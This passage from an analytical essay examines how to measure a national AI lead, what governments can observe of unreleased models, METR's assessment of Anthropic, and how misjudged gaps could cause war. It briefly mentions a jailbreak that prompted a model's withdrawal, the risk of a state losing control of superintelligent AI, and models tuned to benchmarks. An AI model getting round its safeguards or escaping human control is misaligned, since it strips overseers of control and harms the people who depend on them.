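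Better data would have a limited effect on the scores. The index gives the best country on each indicator 1, the worst 0 and the others a value in between. If it used shares of world compute, the United States would get 1 and China 10/72, or about 0.14. The difference, multiplied by 3.75, is 3.2 points out of 100. A lead of seventy to one instead of seven to one would add only another half a point.

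The AI score also gives a country points for each AI law it passes, whether the law helps developers or stops them. It uses the number of internet users as a proxy for data, which favours populous countries even though developers everywhere train on much of the same public text. Nothing in the score measures adoption, so a country whose firms and ministries used no AI could come first if its investors, researchers and laboratories did well enough.

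### Two proposals from 2026

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose four measures of national power in agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue complex goals with some independence. They compare it to air power, where analysts sort fighter aircraft into generations and a few of the newest can beat many old ones. The first measure is the total compute a nation can use to run such systems. The other three count its frontier models in the current generation, in the last three generations, and in total.

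The measures express compute in zettaFLOPS, or billions of trillions of calculations per second, but no scores have been calculated yet. The first measure can be roughly estimated. At two petaflops per H100 with 8-bit numbers, 500,000 of these chips make one zettaFLOPS. If the world has 44 million H100-equivalents, the American share would be about 63 zettaFLOPS and the Chinese share about 9.

Counts of models would show a much smaller lead. Stanford's report attributes 50 models to the United States and 30 to China, according to Caixin Global. Not all of those are frontier models, but the example shows how counting models could make a seven-to-one lead look like less than two to one. Counting also ranks a country whose developers release ten similar models above a country whose developers release a single better model.

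Clancy and Naugle would separately measure AI sovereignty, the share of a nation's compute and models that it controls without foreign help. The result depends on how strictly one defines control. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Excluding rented chips gives a sovereignty score of 64 percent, while counting only chips that Chinese companies made gives 32 percent. For a state that expects a blockade or stricter export controls, the 64 percent figure is probably more relevant to the next few months and the 32 percent figure to the period after that.

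The Effective Cognitive Population starts from people instead of chips. Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, weights a country's population by its skills and by how well placed it is to use AI:

ECP = N × H × (1 + A × C)

N is population. H is the share of full potential productivity that a child born in the country can expect to reach over a lifetime, based on World Bank data about health, schooling and work. A represents the opportunity to use AI, measured as the average of the country's scores for digital infrastructure and innovation. C represents the conditions that let AI use spread, which Shin measures by regulation and ethics. A and C both come from an International Monetary Fund index and run from 0 to 1.

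A country of 100 million people with H at 0.5, A at 0.8 and C at 0.5 has an effective population of 100 million × 0.5 × 1.4, or 70 million. If C fell to 0, the AI term would be zero and the effective population would drop to 50 million, however good the country's networks were, because opportunity adds nothing when the conditions for using it are missing.

Shin tested the measure on 144 countries by checking how well it matched their GDP in 2024. The skills-adjusted population alone explained 84.9 percent of the variation, and adding the AI term raised this to 88.2 percent. The gain is small, and it concerns GDP, not power. The data also gave no statistical support for multiplying A by C, which Shin describes as a planning rule rather than a causal finding.

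The formula is limited as a measure of an AI lead because the AI term can at most double a country's score. China has about 4.1 times as many people as the United States, so even if the United States had perfect conditions for AI and China had none, the American score would be higher only if Americans' expected productivity were also more than twice as high. The formula includes neither chips nor models, so a country that rents all its AI from abroad can score as well as the one that supplies it. Shin designed the formula for planners who want to know what holds their own country back, and it suits that purpose better than measuring an AI lead.

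### Compute as a seventh component

The simplest repair to CINC is to add each state's share of world compute as a seventh component with equal weight. As in the example of the atomic monopoly, the new score is

(6 × CINC + compute share) / 7

With the 2007 scores and compute shares of 72 and 10 percent, the United States gets (0.852 + 0.72) / 7 = 0.225 and China gets (1.194 + 0.10) / 7 = 0.185. Adding compute to the index changes China's lead of 0.057 to a U.S. lead of 0.040.

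This calculation compares compute in 2026 with steel, soldiers and cities in 2007, and China's lead on the old components has probably grown since then. Adding compute puts the United States ahead only if China's lead in the six-component score is below 0.62 / 6, or about 0.103. China's share of world steel production has risen from about 36 percent in 2007 to more than half, while the American share has fallen from about 7 to 4 percent. Those changes alone raise China's lead to about 0.09. Growth in China's share of energy use could push the lead past 0.103, and adding compute would then no longer put the United States ahead.

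Equal weight is also one choice among many. If compute counted as a fourth area beside population, industry and the military, its weight would be 25 percent.

| Weight on compute | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.142 | 0.199 |
| 5% | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| 8.4% | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| 14.3% (one of seven equal components) | 0.225 | 0.185 |
| 25% (one of four equal areas) | 0.287 | 0.174 |

With the 2007 scores, the two countries change places when compute is given a weight of 8.4 percent. If China's lead on the old components is now 0.09, they change places at 12.7 percent. The data provide no basis for choosing between a weight of 5 percent and one of 25 percent, so the ranking depends on the judgment of whoever sets the weight.

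### Adding or multiplying

When an index adds up its components, a state can make up for anything it lacks with more of something else. If chips were one of seven equally weighted components, a small island that owned all the world's chips and had no soldiers, steel or energy would score 1/7, or 0.143, slightly more than the United States did in 2007. But its neighbours could cut off its electricity or land a few hundred troops.

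Multiplying prevents this, since a score of zero on one component makes the whole product zero. To keep the same weights, one raises each part to the power of its weight:

CINC^(6/7) × (compute share)^(1/7)

The United States then scores 0.179 and China 0.180, so the clear American lead disappears even though the inputs and weights are unchanged.

| Method | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| CINC alone | 0.142 | 0.199 |
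| Compute added as a seventh component | 0.225 | 0.185 |
| Multiplied, with the same weights | 0.179 | 0.180 |
| Multiplied, with equal weights for CINC and compute | 0.102 | 0.020 |

The last row is one share times the other, and it puts the United States ahead by five to one. Multiplying therefore depends on the weights as much as adding does. It also implies, absurdly, that a country with no AI chips would have no power at all, even if it had nuclear weapons and a million soldiers.

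A reasonable compromise is to multiply compute by adoption and add the result to the other components, because compute adds nothing unless someone uses it, while soldiers and factories are useful without AI. Suppose the United States and the rest of the world each put 20 percent of their compute to uses that increase their power, and China put 60 percent because its government directs more of what companies do. Multiplying compute by use and converting the results to world shares gives the United States 60 percent and China 25 percent. Adding those shares to CINC as a seventh component gives the United States a score of 0.207 and China 0.206.

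The assumed threefold difference in use removes almost all of the lead from a sevenfold difference in chips. Neither the Lowy nor the Harvard index measures that kind of use directly, and surveys that ask firms whether they use AI don't show how much of the work they do with it matters to the state.

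## What governments can see of an AI lead

Analysts can put into an index only what somebody can observe, and for AI that depends heavily on who is looking.

| Evidence of an AI lead | Who can observe it |
|---|---|
| Data centres and their power supply | Anyone with satellite images and planning records |
| Released models | Anyone who can buy access or download them |
| Unreleased models | The developer and those it chooses to show |
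| Speed of research | The developer and those it chooses to show |
| Military and intelligence uses | The agency involved and some of its contractors |

### Buildings and released models

Data centres are hard to hide. From the size of the halls, the cooling equipment and the nearest substation, an analyst can estimate a site's power supply and then its number of chips. The chip estimate depends on the type of chip. An H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so 200 megawatts can run about 143,000 of them. The Abilene site uses roughly that much power for some 100,000 newer chips, which would count as about 250,000 H100-equivalents if they are B200s. Someone who sees only the building and assumes it holds H100s could therefore underestimate its compute by a factor of 1.75. They also can't tell from the building whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or working for an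 intelligence agency. Smuggling and cloud rental add to the uncertainty.

Any government can test a released model, but it learns more from one it can download, because its experts can study the model's internal workings and run it without the developer knowing. Chinese firms release more of their best models for download, so American analysts get a closer look at Chinese models than Chinese analysts get at American ones. American companies disclose more about their data centres, so Chinese analysts have the better view of those.

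Tests of released models can't show the full size of the lead, because developers use their models internally before releasing them. Suppose the best released Chinese model is six months behind the best released American one. If American developers hold a new model back for four months and Chinese developers for one, the gap between their best internal models is nine months. Outsiders don't know these delays precisely.

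Military uses are even harder to observe. The public knows about Project Maven largely because the Pentagon and its contractors have talked about it for years. An agency that used AI to read a rival's messages would keep that secret, and the rival might suspect it only because the other side's negotiators seemed unusually well informed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is probably the best view outsiders have had of the hidden part of an AI lead. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company. They held about 15 interviews, reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment,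 though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The published case rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

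METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9 in a 1.9-fold speedup, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

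Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

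Anthropic's stated reason, that the information could speed up other developers, is plausible. An estimate of how productive each kind of research has been would help a competitor decide where to put its staff. But the public now has no way to check the conclusion of the people who saw the evidence.

Internal models show that AI progress has accelerated beyond a single jump. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration surprised even people who follow AI for a living. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the acceleration "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The most bullish of them had given even odds that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before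 2029, and all of them now think this will probably happen in 2027.

A foreign ministry that relied on public information would probably have made the same large mistake. Suppose Chinese developers still improve their models at the old rate and copy nothing. In a year, the gap grows by 2.4 months of progress at the old rate if American progress is 1.2 times as fast, and by 12 months if it is twice as fast.

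Outsiders can use the published figure to estimate some of what Anthropic withheld. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries this for the productivity of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. Models improve partly through better methods and partly through more training compute. Suppose methods supply 60 percent of the growth and compute supplies the rest at an unchanged rate. For overall progress to double, methods must improve m times as fast:

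0.4 + 0.6m = 2, so m ≈ 2.7

Finding new methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a 2.7-fold increase in that rate would require about 7 times as much labour (2.7²). Cotra's range is 4 to 9, which she raises to about 10 because researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but every step adds an assumption, and a rival that made the same calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

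Friendly governments have had trouble getting the evidence too. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report and its redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White refused him the unredacted version and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

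### What Washington can see

The leading AI developers are in the United States, but the American government depends largely on what they volunteer. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

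Officials can still miss a lot under this arrangement. A developer can decline to take part. A model that is excellent at AI research but unremarkable at hacking might not be covered. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, and a model that a company keeps for its own research has no release date. Even when a developer shares a model as planned, officials see it late. If the developer uses the model internally for four months and shares it for the last 30 days, officials first see it about three months after the company's staff did.

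Events soon after the order suggest that officials sometimes learned about problems after others did. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), not a formal test. If so, the government learned about the problem from another company, after the release.

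But the same events gave developers a strong reason to disclose more. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the left-leaning Center for American Progress that is very critical of the president, argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. Officials who can stop a release can also question the developer first, so the government may know considerably more now than it did in June.

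The US government keeps secret how much more it can see. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the administration would not disclose the contents of its framework for reviewing AI before release, or who had seen it. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a lawsuit, including the seven-page framework, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). It has also reportedly told its testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to a June article, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026).

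The US government is probably best informed about hacking, because it has classified tests and OpenAI and Anthropic told it about the cryptographic weaknesses before anyone else. It probably knows least about research speed, which the order doesn't mention. In September, an American official who wanted to know how fast the country's lead was growing would have found a more cautious answer in Anthropic's public documents than in its private ones.

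### Showing a strength or hiding it

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (winter 2019/20), Green and Long study the choice of whether to reveal what they call clandestine capabilities, military strengths that depend on secrecy to work. A state that reveals such a capability may impress its rival, but the rival can then take steps against it. Secrecy keeps the capability effective but brings no political benefit, because the rival remains "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power".

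Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime competition often have reason to reveal secret military capabilities, though most earlier scholars thought they had little. A state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could duplicate and that its rival may be unable to counter. Two older cases fit this well. Britain hid that it was reading German Enigma messages, because Germany could have changed its ciphers within weeks. In 1980 the United States announced that it was developing aircraft that radar could barely detect, years before they were ready for combat, and the Soviet Union could not quickly replace its radars.

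Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a government might also reveal something about a new capability because a rival that only partly understands it may spend heavily on the wrong defences.

The choice can be put as a simple inequality. Let D be the political gain from showing the capability, V its value in a conflict, q the probability of that conflict, and c the share of the value that the rival could remove once it knew. Revealing pays if

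D > q × c × V

If an AI advantage would be worth 100 in a conflict, and the chance of conflict is 10 percent, then revealing it to a rival who could remove 90 percent of that value creates an expected loss of 9. If the rival could remove only 10 percent, the expected loss is 1.

Publishing a mathematical proof shows what an AI system can do while giving up almost no military advantage, so c is close to zero. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would give China nothing to take countermeasures against. The remaining risk is that rivals learn what is possible and try harder to build the same thing. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this spread of technology in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long. Publishing benchmark scores also gives away little. Selling access to the model behind them gives away more, because a rival can train its own model on the answers.

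A single software flaw is the opposite case. A rival that learns of it repairs it, so c is nearly 1. But a model that finds flaws by the hundred can replace the ones that are disclosed, which is Green and Long's condition about duplication. Anthropic could therefore demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities by helping to repair Firefox, because the model could still find more bugs. AI may make states more willing to reveal their cyber capabilities than they were when each flaw took a skilled team months to find.

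The ability to break encryption falls somewhere in between. If a country announces that it has this ability, a rival can switch to a newer standard. The country then loses access to the rival's future messages but can still read those it has already intercepted.

*Conceal or Reveal?* deals with states that control their own secrets, but with AI the company often decides what to reveal. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the cryptographic weaknesses. That seems the right decision for the internet, but an intelligence agency that had stored many foreign messages and hoped to collect more might have preferred to keep the weaknesses secret.

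### What a rival should believe

Companies have reasons to overstate their progress, since appearing ahead attracts customers, investors and staff, but they sometimes also have reasons to understate it. A Chinese analyst would therefore be mistaken to discount everything an American developer says about its own progress.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A doubling due to AI is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR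 agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey about model use.

Since the bias can run either way, a rival does better to ask how hard the evidence would be to fake. A computer-checked proof is among the hardest to fake, because mathematicians in Beijing can run the proof checker themselves. But the check doesn't show how much computing time the proof took, how much a human guided the work, or whether the same system could plan a military campaign.

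Benchmark scores are fairly reliable when a model is on sale, because anyone can repeat the test. Scores for unreleased models depend on the developer reporting them honestly. Even repeatable scores can overstate the ability of a model that its developer has tuned to the test, and they become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum.

A claimed cyber capability is easiest to believe when it leads to repairs that outsiders can see. Firefox's code is public, so a rival can count the fixes and judge how serious the bugs were. The cryptographic findings are harder to assess because the methods are secret, but the two companies' hurry to replace their own encryption is unlikely to be a publicity stunt.

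Governments can also learn from securities filings, which deserve more trust than interviews because investors can sue over false statements, though lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in them. Anthropic had to describe its business in such a filing when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Cotra quotes the filing as saying that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Judging by METR's report, Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed that threshold, so the filing may have been too cautious.

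Outsiders cannot verify some of what AI companies say about their progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation for the unusually large jump in ability with Mythos Preview. The company credited human researchers and said it had interviewed the people involved, but called this evidence "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". If a rival accepts this explanation, it should look for a research breakthrough to copy; otherwise, it should worry that AI was already improving itself.

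### What officials and companies say about the gap

Public estimates of the distance between the United States and China range from almost nothing to years.

| Date | Speaker | Size of the gap | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek | Often put at one or two years, but really between originality and imitation | Who invents new methods |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | DeepSeek-V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older | Quality of one released model |
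| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, head of the Chinese firm 01.AI | Three months in some core technologies, with China ahead in other areas | Technologies taken one by one |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping, president of China | No figure, but weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies | Self-reliance |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Three to six months for models, one to two years for chips | Models and chips separately |
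| November 2025 | Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | "Nanoseconds" | None given |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | A matter of months | Quality of models |
| January 2026 | Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu | Possibly widening | Overall progress |
| January 2026 | Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models | Less than a 20 percent chance that a Chinese firm overtakes the American leaders in three to five years | Future breakthroughs |

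Trump's executive order of June 2026 states that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI, without a figure or a yardstick.

The differences in the last column account for much of the disagreement. China could simultaneously be six months behind in released models, two years behind in chips and further behind in inventing new methods. Sacks gave two of these figures together, and newspapers mostly repeated the smaller one.

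The speakers' interests explain some of the rest. Huang wanted permission to sell chips to China, and a tiny gap supports the argument that export controls have failed. Amodei wants stricter controls, and a gap of several months helps his case because it is large enough to be worth defending and small enough to lose. Tang's remark seems more credible than either of theirs because he made it within days of Zhipu's shares beginning to trade in Hong Kong, when a founder would normally want to sound confident. He could still have been arguing for more chips and state support.

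None of these speakers could see both sides' unreleased models. Hassabis and Amodei knew their own companies' models and judged the Chinese ones from what was public, and Tang and Lin were in the reverse position. All the dated estimates in the table were made before April 2026, when Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos Preview. At the pace METR found, Anthropic alone has since made well over a year's progress by the old standard.

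## How misjudging the gap could cause conflict

War destroys lives and money, so if two governments could both foresee how a war would end, they would do better to agree on that result in advance. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) therefore argues that an explanation of war must show not only that a state expected to gain by fighting, but also why the two sides couldn't find a deal that both preferred. One possible reason is a lead in AI that one side can see and the other can't.

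### A dispute with no possible settlement

Fearon treats a dispute as the division of something both states want, such as territory, with a total value of 1. War is a costly lottery in which the winner takes everything. If state A wins with probability p, and war costs the two states c_A and c_B, then A expects to get p − c_A from fighting and B expects 1 − p − c_B. A peaceful division that gives A a share x is better for both sides whenever

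p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The settlements that satisfy this condition form the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so a range exists whenever war costs something and the two sides agree on p, even if one is far stronger. The result also assumes that they can divide the stake and that neither government likes gambling for its own sake.

Suppose the leader in AI knows it has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, because it can disable the rival's networks in ways the rival has never seen. The rival relies on a composite index. The leader has 55 percent of the two countries' combined score, and the rival takes this as the leader's chance of winning. War would also cause each side losses equal to a tenth of the value of what is in dispute.

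| | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimate of the leader's chance of winning | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| What it expects from war | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 |
| Its position in talks | Demands at least 0.8 | Concedes at most 0.65 |

No settlement exists. If the rival knew the truth, the two could settle anywhere between 0.8 and 1. If both believed the index, they could settle between 0.45 and 0.65. In general, the bargaining range disappears when

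p_L − p_R > c_L + c_R

where p_L and p_R are the leader's and the rival's estimates of the leader's chance of winning. In the example, the estimates differ by 0.35 and the costs add up to only 0.2.

A share of the combined score isn't a probability of winning. But a Chinese official who treated the American share of 0.42 in the 2007 CINC scores as the American probability of winning would have an estimate even further from 0.9 than the rival's in the example.

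### Why talking may not help

The leader would struggle to convince the rival of its advantage just by announcing it. If the rival conceded more to any state that claimed a secret weapon, every state would claim one, so Fearon concludes that a claim conveys no information if making it requires no sacrifice or risk. Details of the advantage might convince the rival, but they would also help the rival repair its networks.

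The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 fits this account. Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia would win. Russia had about three times Japan's population and made far more steel. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once. If the Russians put theirs at 90 percent, the two estimates added up to 140 percent, and a settlement was possible only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting would exceed 40 percent of the value of the stake.

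The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. They repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria in 1903. The Tsar refused because he thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack. If the Japanese had explained how they planned to win, they would have lost the advantage of surprise. They attacked in February 1904 and won the war.

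A more careful rival would suspect that the leader was hiding something but might still risk war. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the leader has a hidden AI advantage and would win a war with probability 0.9, and a 40 percent chance that the leader has none and would win with probability 0.55. An offer of 0.8 would satisfy the leader in both cases and leave the rival with 0.2. An offer of 0.45 would satisfy only a leader without the advantage. The rival would then have a 40 percent chance of keeping 0.55 and a 60 percent chance of a war from which it expects nothing, for an average of 0.22. Because 0.22 is more than 0.2, it makes the low offer, even though it thinks war will probably follow. It would offer 0.8 only if it thought the hidden advantage was at least 64 percent likely.

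In real talks the rival could raise its offer after a refusal, so the risk is smaller than this calculation suggests. Whether war breaks out also depends partly on luck. *War Is in the Error Term*, by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, a misleading index can make war more likely, but proving that the index caused a particular war would be very hard.

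### Four ways to misjudge a lead

Either side can overrate or underrate the leader's advantage. In the table, the leader's true chance of winning is 0.7, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and one side at a time misjudges that chance by 0.25.

| Error | Leader demands at least | Rival concedes at most | Settlement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Leader overrates its lead | 0.85 | 0.80 | No |
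| Leader underrates its lead | 0.35 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Rival overrates the lead | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Rival underrates the lead | 0.60 | 0.55 | No |

A rival that trusts a standard index is likely to underrate the lead, because steel output, troop numbers and urban population hardly reflect AI capability. A leader is more likely to overrate its own lead if it counts chips and ignores AI adoption.

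When both sides make the same mistake, they can still settle. If both put the leader's chance of winning at 0.45 instead of 0.7, both will accept any division that gives the leader between 0.35 and 0.55. The leader gets less than its strength would justify, but there is no war. A bad index is therefore most dangerous when one side relies on it and the other has a more accurate estimate.

The two errors that leave room for a settlement can cause trouble later. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 the United States was well ahead. The United States responded to the supposed gap with a large build-up. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba, partly to offset the real American lead, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. A rival that overrates the leader may give way now but conclude that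 it must act before the lead grows.

### When both sides are right

War can also break out when both governments judge the balance correctly. Suppose they dispute something worth 1 unit a year for ten years. The leader would have a 0.55 probability of winning a war today, but 0.9 from next year on because its AI is improving quickly. Each side would lose 1 unit by fighting, whoever won, which is a tenth of the total value.

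If the rival fights now, it expects 0.45 × 10 − 1 = 3.5. If it waits, the leader can offer it at most this year's whole stake, which is worth 1. From next year on, the rival would expect 0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1 from a war, so the leader could take the whole stake without a fight. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, which is less than 3.5, so the rival attacks.

The leader would promise to share in later years, because it too wants to avoid a war now. But nobody could make it keep that promise once it was stronger. This is a commitment problem. As Fearon points out, the weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

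For a dispute without an end date, in which a year counts δ times as much as the year before it, Fearon shows that the rival attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the leader's chances of winning now and later, and c is the rival's losses from war, measured in years' worth of the whole stake. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.26 and the right side is 0.01. The leader's chance of winning could rise from 0.55 to about 0.62 without making war worthwhile for the rival.

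Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over strategic territory to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Steel output and population rarely change fast enough to produce such a shift, but AI research that speeds itself up could.

Powell also doubts that better information always helps. Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure how much he wanted. It went to war after it became more confident that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him. Days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

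The cost of competing may be another reason to fight. According to Powell, a state may attack if maintaining its defences indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A country that has to replace its AI chips every few years to keep up could reach that point even if the balance of power stayed the same.

AI might also increase the advantage of striking first. If the leader wins with probability p_f when it attacks first and p_s when the rival does, Fearon finds that no peaceful settlement is stable when p_f − p_s is greater than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. A stock of undisclosed software flaws could create such a gap, because the first attacker might disable the systems the other side needs to respond. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often sufficient to start a war. European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first in July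 1914, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. First-strike advantages seem more likely to narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make other problems harder to solve.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro connect the commitment problem to poor information in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, the rising state chooses whether to build up its strength. If its rival can see the build-up, the threat of a preventive attack is usually enough to deter it. If the rival can't see well, the rising state may risk a build-up, and the rival may attack to stop one that isn't happening. Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

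A rival that trusts an index that omits AI concedes too little in today's dispute, but it also sees no shift in power that would give it a reason to strike early. A more accurate index would reduce the danger that the rival concedes too little, but could increase the danger of an early strike.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a way to keep the peace that relies on preventive attack. They define superintelligence as AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it might dominate all others or lose control of the AI, and its rivals would have reason to fear both outcomes.

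Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect rivals to threaten sabotage. A rival might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Because a bid for dominance would be so easy to disrupt, no state would make one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

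Critics object that rivals couldn't tell when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch and seismographs can detect a nuclear test, but a training run for a dangerous model may look much like one for a better chatbot. The most important evidence, such as the speed of research and the quality of unreleased models, stays inside the companies.

False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if the rival has good spies. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that the leader is making a bid for dominance. The rival's intelligence service detects 80 percent of real bids and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. The yearly chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so about 30 percent of alarms would be real. A rival that responded to every alarm with sabotage would usually be sabotaging an ordinary project.

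One possible answer is to sabotage early and often, with attacks small enough that a mistake does little harm. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to make the steps of escalation clear and to allow some inspection. Both measures would help, but a victim may be unable to tell a small attack meant as a warning from the start of a larger one, especially if the target belongs to a private company that has done nothing unusual.

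The threat of attack seems most credible against a huge new data centre, which satellites can see and missiles can hit. It is much weaker against a laboratory that finds a better method and runs it on chips it already has. Rivals would probably learn about the method too late, and bombing the building afterwards wouldn't destroy copies of the method or model kept elsewhere.

### Russia before 1914

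Many of the letters and reports leaders wrote in the years before the First World War survive, so historians can compare an index with what those leaders believed. In *The Perception of Power*, Wohlforth (1987) used such documents to study how European officials saw Russia.

The data behind CINC gave Russia 18 percent of world power at the start of the war. Officials' opinions implied that Russia was weaker and Germany stronger, so Wohlforth tried lowering Russia's share to 10 percent and giving Germany the difference. This raised a measure of power concentration from 0.208, close to the lowest value in the data, to 0.244, close to the average. An influential study had found that in the twentieth century, unlike the nineteenth, war was more common when power was evenly spread. That finding depended heavily on three very large wars, including this one, so a small correction to one country's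 share was enough to weaken it considerably, though Wohlforth admits that the 10 percent figure is somewhat arbitrary.

The index was also wrong about timing. An article that relied on its figures found that the great powers were in balance in 1905 and that the balance had shifted towards Russia, France and Britain by 1910. Officials thought the balance was most disturbed in 1905, when Russia had just lost to Japan, and was only starting to recover in 1910.

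Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, found similar differences when they compared CINC with German diplomatic documents. Russia's score jumped around 1904 because it mobilised so many troops for the war with Japan, so the index showed Russia gaining strength during a war it lost. On CINC, Germany drew level with Britain in 1903 or 1904, but German leaders didn't see themselves as Britain's equals until about 1912. Tessman and colleagues judged that 41 of 52 remarks about British power from 1904 to 1913 supported the later date. They classified the remarks themselves to test their own model, so the count is only suggestive.

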